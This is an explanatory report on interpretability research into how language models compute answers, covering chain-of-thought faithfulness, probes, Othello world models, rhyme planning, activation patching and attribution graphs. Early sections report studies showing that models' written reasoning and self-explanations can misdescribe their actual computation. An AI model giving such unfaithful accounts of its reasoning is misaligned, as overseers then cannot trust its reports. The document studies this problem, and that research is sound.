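A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Several experiments described in Quanta Magazine give reasons to doubt that chains of thought are reliably faithful, so reading one may not show which process the model used.

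In 2025 Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Even when the researchers trained a model only on correct steps, it sometimes wrote invalid ones before reaching a correct solution. On this task, a model could succeed without valid written reasoning, so a correct answer did not guarantee that the reasoning was valid.

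A 2024 study at New York University found that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. A model runs all its layers at every position in the text, so extra tokens let it do more computation even if they mean nothing. Suppose it has to find out whether any three of 12 numbers add up to a multiple of ten. There are 220 sets of three, and the model could check different sets at different dots.

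Dots help much less when each step depends on the one before, as in the Tower of Hanoi. When a model writes down a move, the move becomes part of its input, and the model can work out the next one from there. A dot adds no such result, because it is the same whatever the model has worked out. Later positions can still read the hidden states at the dots, but each step done this way uses up some of the model's limited number of layers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do some tasks without writing meaningful words, but it doesn't show that a model could work out a long proof that way.

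In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested leading open models on standard mathematics questions and found that between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer. Removing half of the steps barely reduced performance.

The other 40% to 70% of the steps have a larger effect. A step can also seem useless because the text repeats it. If a chain of thought works out the boat's position at noon twice, deleting either one may change nothing, but deleting both would change the answer. Even so, these results mean we can't safely assume that every line is part of the process.

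The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that these experiments may not apply to the strongest current models. Outsiders can't repeat them on the unit distance proof without the original chain of thought. The finished proof can't replace the chain of thought, because it only has to show why the theorem is true. Mathematicians also leave out their dead ends when they write up a result.

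### Asking the model to explain itself

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the one. But inside the model, one path had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

The explanation describes a correct way to add, and it matches what people usually write when asked how they did a sum. A model can learn that explanation from text and learn to add in some other way, with nothing in training to make the two agree. A convincing account of how a model found a proof could be wrong for the same reason.

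Training can bring a model's explanations closer to its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one task they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, then asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint. They could check the reply by removing the hint. If the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that its answer would change to B.

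They trained the model on correct explanations of this kind. But training can change how a model answers the questions themselves, which makes the explanations out of date. They therefore added a penalty for such changes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(e \mid q)\right]}_{\text{explanations}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\right]}_{\text{change in behaviour}}$$

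The first part is the error on the explanation $e$ that the model should give to question $q$. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for how far the model's probabilities for answers $y$ to ordinary inputs $x$ have moved from those of the original model, $p_0$.

The model's behaviour still changed somewhat, so on some questions the explanation that was correct for the original model was wrong for the trained one. In 79% of these cases, the trained model's explanations favoured its own current behaviour, whereas a model that had only learned to imitate its training examples should have described the original's. The figure was 82% for judging people's conduct in stories from Reddit and 63% for predicting whether the model would refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

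Guo and colleagues also used activation patching to move hidden states between pairs of questions in which the same hint affected the answer differently. Replacements that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the trained model's explanations depend on much of the same computation as its answers.

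The method also worked with training explanations taken from similar models in other families, so developers may not need to keep producing new explanations as a model changes. But Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model has complete access to its own computations. It learned to predict which parts of the input affect its answer, which is much less than describing how it gets from the input to the answer.

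On the river problem, such a model might correctly report that its answer would change if the current turned at 11:00 instead of noon. The answer would change whether the model used a general procedure, rules of thumb, or a template with slots for two legs. With this report, an investigator would not need to test the change, but still would not know whether the model had kept track of the boat.

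## Probing for an internal record of the situation described

The usual way to find out whether a model keeps track of the boat as it reads is to train a probe for the boat's position at noon. An investigator runs the model on many descriptions of boat trips, saves the hidden state at the word "noon" in each, and labels it with the boat's true position. A linear probe then turns each hidden state $h$ into a probability for every possible position:

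$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ contains a row of weights for each position, so a position's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, plus a constant from $b$. Softmax, described in the first section, turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the model. The investigator then tests the probe on trips left out of training.

A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of units, so it can find more complicated patterns, but it can also do more of the computation itself. Suppose the hidden state holds the boat's speed and the number of hours as two separate numbers. A linear probe can't multiply them, but a nonlinear one can learn to, and then output a position that the model never computed.

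### How much a probe's accuracy means

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

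| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 extra units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 extra units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large nonlinear one can learn nearly any labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe's success depends on. The model may still contain the information. Two other useful baselines are the same probe on a network with random weights and a program that guesses the labels from the text alone.

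Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which a model gave a wrong answer although a probe could read the right one from its last layer. In one condition, the probe found the right answer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong, about 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this more directly, using a probe that predicts from Gemma-2-9B's hidden states whether a statement is true. The researchers split the hidden states into features and ranked them once by their effect on the probe and once by their effect on the model's output. The two rankings had little in common. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing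 random ones changed 1%.

Researchers often call an internal record of a situation a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defines this as a simplified version of the situation that the network's computation passes through on its way to the output. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might convert its camera images into a position on a floor plan and choose its movements from that position. In work on robots and game-playing agents, however, the term usually means a system that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions, as the survey *World Models* (2026) explains. An internal record of the boat's position at noon would be a world model in the first sense if the model used it to produce its output.

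### A board inside a model that saw only moves

The best-known evidence for such a record comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out the board position from a list of moves therefore requires tracking every colour change.

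Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, written as sequences of squares. The model never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the model had memorised games, they trained another copy after removing every game that opened on a particular one of the four possible first squares, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

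They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes cut the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but it stayed at about 26% on the random one. This gap suggests that the nonlinear probes relied at least partly on information the network had learned to represent.

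To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They adjusted the hidden states in small steps until the probe decoded a different colour for one disc, and then let the model continue. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted every move the model wrongly included or left out. Across 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have learned its responses from examples of those boards. The average number of errors in these cases was 0.06.

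Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they labelled discs as black or white. The model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so a disc's label switches every turn. Linear probes using "mine" and "yours" read 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

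A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = m\,t$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives their product in all four cases. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even if the hidden state contains both numbers exactly.

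The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the hidden state at every layer. This edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, treat the change of labels as a warning that probes may reflect researchers' own concepts. For example, a probe for truth may instead be detecting what experts widely believe, since in most datasets the true statements are also widely believed by experts. This is less of a problem in Othello, because editing the supposed board had the effects that changing a real board would have.

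In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they all learned similar features of the board.

### One board or many local rules?

The Othello model seems to choose legal moves by combining its internal record of the board with some shorter route. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the correct list of moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board still changed the model's moves in late positions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), for example, gives the common summary that the model first updates its board and then uses it to choose legal moves, which leaves out any shorter route.

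*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, looked at how the model works out the board and describes many rules that each cover a small area. One rule applies when someone plays on A4 and the next two squares, B4 and C4, are already occupied. It shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The shift is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct it.

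The model also seems to choose moves using local rules. Single units in three of the middle layers matched, almost perfectly, about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Some other units responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares are rarely legal early on. The researchers' best guess was that the model uses a "bag of independent heuristics", but they couldn't rule out that it had also learned one short algorithm.

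Commenters on the report suggested that a list of local rules may be what an algorithm looks like in this kind of network. The obvious method updates the board after each move, which can take 60 consecutive steps, but the model has only eight layers. The layers that work out the board after one move can't start from the finished board after the previous move, because they receive only the output of earlier layers. An ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of separate local checks if a computer ran all the checks at once. If a short description generates the whole list of rules, the list could still count as a general procedure. One test would be whether the rules for different squares are shifted copies of each other.

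A model can have a single record of the board and still compute it with many rules of thumb. The edits are good evidence for the record, and the local rules describe how the model fills it in. Two of the candidate processes listed in the first section, "tracking the state" and "rules of thumb", can therefore both describe the same model.

### A taxi model with an impossible map

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model keeps an internal record of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

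They therefore proposed two tests that compare longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the continuations the model allows after one but not the other are the right ones.

The models tested were trained on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes computed after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

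| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 100% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The 100% figures for the three models are rounded.)

The probe could nearly always find the taxi's location, but what the model allowed next also depended on how the taxi had got there. The low distinction scores of the shortest-route models may partly reflect their training data, which contained few legal turns that made the trip longer. That doesn't explain the first model's compression score, because the shortest way onward from an intersection is the same whichever way the taxi arrived. The compression test is strict, though, since a pair fails if its continuations differ at all.

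Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. Their program kept to real streets wherever it could, but it had to add streets with impossible orientations and others that passed over other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

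Detours disrupted the shortest-route model, as one would expect if its internal map were inaccurate. When a program replaced 1% of the model's turns with other legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the program replaced half its turns.

The Othello model trained on random games did well on the same tests. A second model, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, did poorly and failed as soon as it met unexpected moves. Vafa and colleagues write that the two models had scored similarly on the older measures. But Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had an error rate of at least 9.4% on the championship model, compared with 1.7% on the random-game model, so the probes had already detected some of the difference.

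### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a different test of how a model generalises from a small amount of new training. They call it an inductive bias probe, although it uses only the model's outputs, not its hidden states. An inductive bias is a tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. For example, if a model has learned to represent a game in terms of the board, it should easily learn new tasks that depend on the board.

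For a game, the researchers give each possible state a random label, 0 or 1. They train the model further on a small set $D$ of labelled sequences and record its answers $f_D(x)$ for new ones, then repeat this with many sets of labels. Two scores summarise the results:

$$R = \Pr\big[f_D(x) = f_D(x') \mid \text{same state}\big]$$

$$S = \Pr\big[f_D(x) \neq f_D(x') \mid \text{different states}\big]$$

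A model that gives every sequence the same answer gets a perfect $R$ but an $S$ of zero, so both scores matter. On Othello, a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained to predict moves had an $R$ of 0.70 and an $S$ of 0.62. A transformer that started from random weights instead scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the board a more natural basis for new tasks. The models tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves.

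This result doesn't necessarily contradict the successful edits to the Othello board. Those edits test whether the model uses a board when it predicts moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether the model uses that board when it is trained further on a new task, which the model may not do even if the board is there.

Their main example was planetary motion. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. It predicted new positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force depends on the two masses and the distance $r$ between them:

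$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ for one and $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ for another. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

A model can predict well without learning the law behind its predictions, though it may have learned another general method. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the first model received its data. It had 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate, so neighbouring positions started out no more related than distant ones. Without an accurate map of positions, the model couldn't work out distances, let alone forces.

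Liu and colleagues gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, in a simpler setting with one planet, and added noise in training to make them more robust. When the models received 100 past positions, a linear probe could recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but forces less well (about 0.9). When they received only the last two positions, the probe recovered forces at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The models given 100 positions seem to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while those given two seem to calculate forces, as Newton did.

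The Keplerian models also made better long-range predictions. Fitting an ellipse is a general procedure for a single planet orbiting a sun, but it would fail if another star passed close by. Liu and colleagues read the hidden states but didn't edit them, so their evidence that the models use these quantities is weaker than the evidence for the Othello board.

Vafa and colleagues' measures are all behavioural tests. They are useful because an ordinary probe can find several records in the same hidden states without showing which one the model uses. Friedman and Duede likewise argue that probes rule out too few alternatives unless researchers also study behaviour in many settings.

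### State tracking in language models

Othello and orbits are small systems with exact rules. Ordinary text is harder for a model to follow, but *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even models with fewer than a billion parameters can keep track of entities in natural stories.

In the study of seven boxes described in the first section, Tang and colleagues used probes to check whether the model kept a running record of the boxes' contents. They read the hidden state of CodeLlama-13B just before its answer. One set of probes predicted the location of every object, and was right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model represented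 the contents of the box it was asked about, but had no record of all seven that a linear probe could read.

Another experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, tracks the state of a login page. Users must log in before they can write anything, three failed attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count. The experimenters ran about 4,000 invented sessions through the model. The text never stated whether the account was locked, and the third failure produced the same error message as the first two.

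A linear probe read the current state correctly 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a program given only the text. The strongest evidence comes from sessions in which the same events, such as logging in and out, lead to different states depending on their order. On these sessions the probe scored 80.8%, while a method that ignores order can score at most 60.4%. The hidden states therefore contained information about the order of events, not just which ones occurred.

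But the probe couldn't distinguish two failed attempts from three. When the experimenters restricted the choice to these two states in the order-dependent sessions, its accuracy was 50.8%, no better than chance. Stating the rules at the start raised this only to 56%. As the amount of irrelevant text after a second failure increased, the probe more often classified the account as locked.

To check whether the model had stored a wrong count, the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If it had stored a definite one, both probes should have detected it. They agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe got wrong, which suggests that they were not detecting a stored count.

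A linear probe can fail because its labels don't match the way a model stores the information, as the early Othello probes did. The failed probe for the count is therefore not enough to support the experimenters' conclusion that the model doesn't store the count at all. The experimenters also didn't edit the hidden states, so we don't know whether the model uses the states that the probe could read.

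*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) did make such edits, in six larger models that were counting items. Replacing the whole final hidden state with one from a different prompt changed the first token of the answer to match that prompt. Replacing only the part that a linear probe had identified as the count never had this effect, so the answer didn't depend on that part alone, even though the count could be read from it.

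### What to look for in the river problem

For the boat, the labels need to separate position from quantities that usually change with it. If every boat drifts east at 2 km/h until noon, its position in kilometres is twice the number of hours travelled, and a probe could succeed by reading the time. The speeds and starting times therefore have to vary, and some boats should turn before noon. At 2 km/h, a boat that drifts east from 10:00 is 4 km east of its starting point at noon. A boat that drifts west from 8:00 to 9:00 and then east until noon is also 4 km east, but it has travelled 8 km. A probe for position should give 4 km east for both boats, while a probe for distance should give 4 km for the first and 8 km for the second.

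Some pairs of trips should differ only in word order. For example, a boat that goes east for two hours and west for three ends 2 km west, and one that goes west for two hours and east for three ends 2 km east. The probe should also read one hidden state at a time, because a decoder that sees the whole story might do the tracking itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* separates what a single hidden state contains from what a decoder can piece together across several sentences.

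If the probe finds no position at noon, the model may still use a general procedure that starts only when the question comes. If the probe does find one, the next step is to change it, for example by editing the hidden states so that the probe reads 8 km east at noon instead of 4. If the model uses that position, its answer for 15:00 should move from 2 km west to 2 km east, and its answer for 13:00 from 2 km east to 6 km east. If only the answer for 15:00 changes, the edit has probably altered a prepared answer rather than a record of the boat's position.

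## Changing internal states: is a rhyme planned or improvised?

An edit like the one proposed for the boat can also show whether a model has chosen a word before it writes the words leading up to it. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

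A model could write that line in two ways. It could improvise, choosing each word as it comes and dealing with the rhyme only when the line already reads "His hunger was like a starving". Or it could plan, settling on "rabbit" at the line break and then choosing words that lead up to it. Both processes can produce equally good lines, or even the same line, so the couplet doesn't show which one the model used.

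*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that prepare for the planned one (backward planning). Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it reaches "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". If that representation causes the model to write "Austin" later, this is forward planning. It probably isn't backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

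A probe that predicts a future word doesn't establish either condition. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could probably predict many later outputs of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although that task needs no plan. To test for planning, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe how the output changes.

### Activation patching

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied activation patching to pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The procedure has four steps:

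1. Run the model on the "fear" line and save its hidden state at one layer and one position.
2. Run the model on the "fright" line (the clean run), but replace its hidden state at that layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the model complete the second line.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the second line rhymes with "fear".

One patched run produced "and hoped that someone would appear". When Ma and Rui instead inserted a list of zeros, or a hidden state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, hardly any lines switched to the other rhyme. So the effect depends on what the inserted state contains, not just on disturbing the model.

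Replacing the hidden state at "fright" should change the rhyme whether the model plans or improvises, because a model that improvises can still use that word when it reaches the rhyme. Replacing the state at the line break is more informative, because this should change the rhyme if the model has already gathered information about the rhyme there and uses it later, but not if the model takes the rhyme directly from "fright".

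Ma and Rui tried both positions in 14 open models from three families. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the hidden states at all layers at once, for the largest model in each family and one smaller Gemma model. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
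| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, replacing the model's internal state at the rhyme word worked in early layers but mostly stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Replacing the state at the line break began to work at about the same depth and switched the rhyme in 63% of lines at layer 33. The 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the experiment used only five pairs of lines and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between them.

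In the largest model of each family, however, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme word much better from the model's internal state at the line break than from its state at the next word. The Qwen and Llama models therefore had the information at the line break but didn't rely on it there. Ma and Rui suggest that it may simply accumulate there because attention heads copy it from the earlier rhyme word.

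The Gemma-3-27B result is evidence of forward planning for a rhyme sound, but not necessarily for a particular word. Ma and Rui counted only whether the rhyme changed, so their patching experiment didn't test backward planning. They acknowledge that an inserted state might influence the output in ways the model's own state normally doesn't.

### Path patching

Path patching follows information along a particular route through the model. Ma and Rui used it to find which attention heads carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the rhyme word, and tested the highest-ranked ones together.

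They first ran the model on the "fright" line, replacing only the hidden state at "fright", and saved each head's output at the line break. They then ran the model on the unedited line and inserted only the chosen heads' saved outputs at the line break. Any change in the rhyme must then have come from the edit to the rhyme word, carried to the line break by those heads.

Replacing five heads together, all in layers 28 and 30, switched the rhyme in 57% of lines. That is about 90% of the 63% that Ma and Rui got by replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Replacing control sets of heads had no effect. No single head mattered on its own, probably because the other four still passed on the original rhyme. The 90% figure is uncertain because its interval extends past 100%, and Ma and Rui say that more couplets might reveal different heads for different rhymes.

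### Steering

Steering adds a direction to a hidden state instead of replacing it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, calculated the average hidden state at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", and the average for lines that rhyme with "pain". To steer a new line from rhyme $A$ to rhyme $B$, they added a multiple of the difference:

$$h' = h + m\,(\bar{h}_B - \bar{h}_A), \qquad m = 1.5$$

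They did this at one layer and one position, then let the model write the next line normally. Each average came from 85 lines. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual lines, so the difference should mostly reflect what the lines in each group share, including their rhyme.

They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the rhyme word changed the rhyme in all of them. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for the models both studies tested.

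Maar and colleagues also looked for backward planning. They deleted the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what remained, such as "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that a rhyme was needed. If the model had written the original line towards "trick", the remaining words should make an ending with that rhyme more likely. All the models produced a last word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the rhyme they had been steered towards about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

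The edits sometimes changed several words. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering also worked on questions. When Maar and colleagues steered the models at the question mark towards a different answer, for instance from "eye" to "heart", the models used "an" less often and "a" more often. The edit had therefore shifted the choice of article to suit the noun that would follow it. From these results, they concluded that planning is universal among language models and present from 1 billion parameters upwards.

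### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Patching and steering can show where a model uses information, but they don't break the computation down into steps. Doing so is hard partly because the model's units usually respond to many unrelated things. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed imitating part of each layer with a network that is easier to read.

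The part they imitate is the MLP, the component that transforms each position's list of numbers separately. A transcoder receives the same input $h$ as the MLP and tries to reproduce its output $y$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ is a feature. Training rewards the transcoder for copying the MLP accurately while keeping nearly all the features at zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. For example, they label a feature "Texas" if it is active on mentions of Texas.

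*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced one another on the way to one particular output. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the connection to feature $t$ has strength $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is

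$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

A feature becomes active if the sum of the contributions to it passes its threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature contributes $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and a "capital" feature contributes $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. The total is 2.3. If the threshold is 2, the "Austin" feature needs both contributions to become active.

A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth but reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. They then group similar features by hand. The simplified graph is a hypothesis about the model, which researchers test by changing the features in the model itself.

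### Recall or composition: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues used a geography question to show how such a test works. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have learned this answer as a single fact, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

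They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same question asked about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A stored answer to the whole question wouldn't change this way, so the model must have used its internal representation of the state to find the capital. Replacements that weren't US states sometimes worked too, but required stronger edits.

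Both facts could still come from memory. The experiment shows that the model can combine them, using the result of one as the input to the next, and that the same connection works for more than one state. In this report's terms, the model recombines stored facts through a step that has some generality.

The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues describe as shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route. These connections may be partly an effect of the method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a small artificial model that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step connections that gives the same behaviour. This kind of error hides intermediate steps, so it casts more doubt on the direct connections than on the route through Texas.

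### "Rabbit" at the line break

For the couplet about the carrot, the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the end of the second line to select "rabbit".

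When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words before it as well. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was a powerful habit". A separate graph for the word "like" supported the same explanation, because the "rabbit" features activated features that typically precede phrases such as "like a". The plan affected both the last word and the words leading up to it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

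They also tried the edit at each token, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature from another poem. Only the edit at the line break affected the last word.

In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The inserted word overrode the rhyme, but the line still makes sense. The model is unlikely to have memorised suitable lines for all these unusual combinations, so it was probably writing new text to fit the inserted word.

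Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about the model's normal process than inserting "green", because the model had activated the "rabbit" features itself. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may plan only some of its rhymes.

A newer method translates hidden states into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that in Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, the method revealed a plan to end a couplet with "rabbit". As with a probe's prediction, researchers need to edit the hidden state to confirm that the model uses what the translation describes.

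### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models.

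The transcoder is also an imperfect copy. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect match. In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest predictions.

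To study a particular prompt, the researchers add terms that correct the transcoder's errors. The corrected version exactly matches the model's output on that prompt, but it may reach that output by a different process. They checked this by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. One layer after the change, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

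The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as fixed. They show what information an attention head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first word. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", one crucial interaction worked by changing where the heads attended, so the graph couldn't show it. This matters for rhymes because the process partly involves attending to the word that sets the rhyme. A graph of Gemma-3-27B could show what information the five heads moved to the line break, but not why they attended to the rhyme word.

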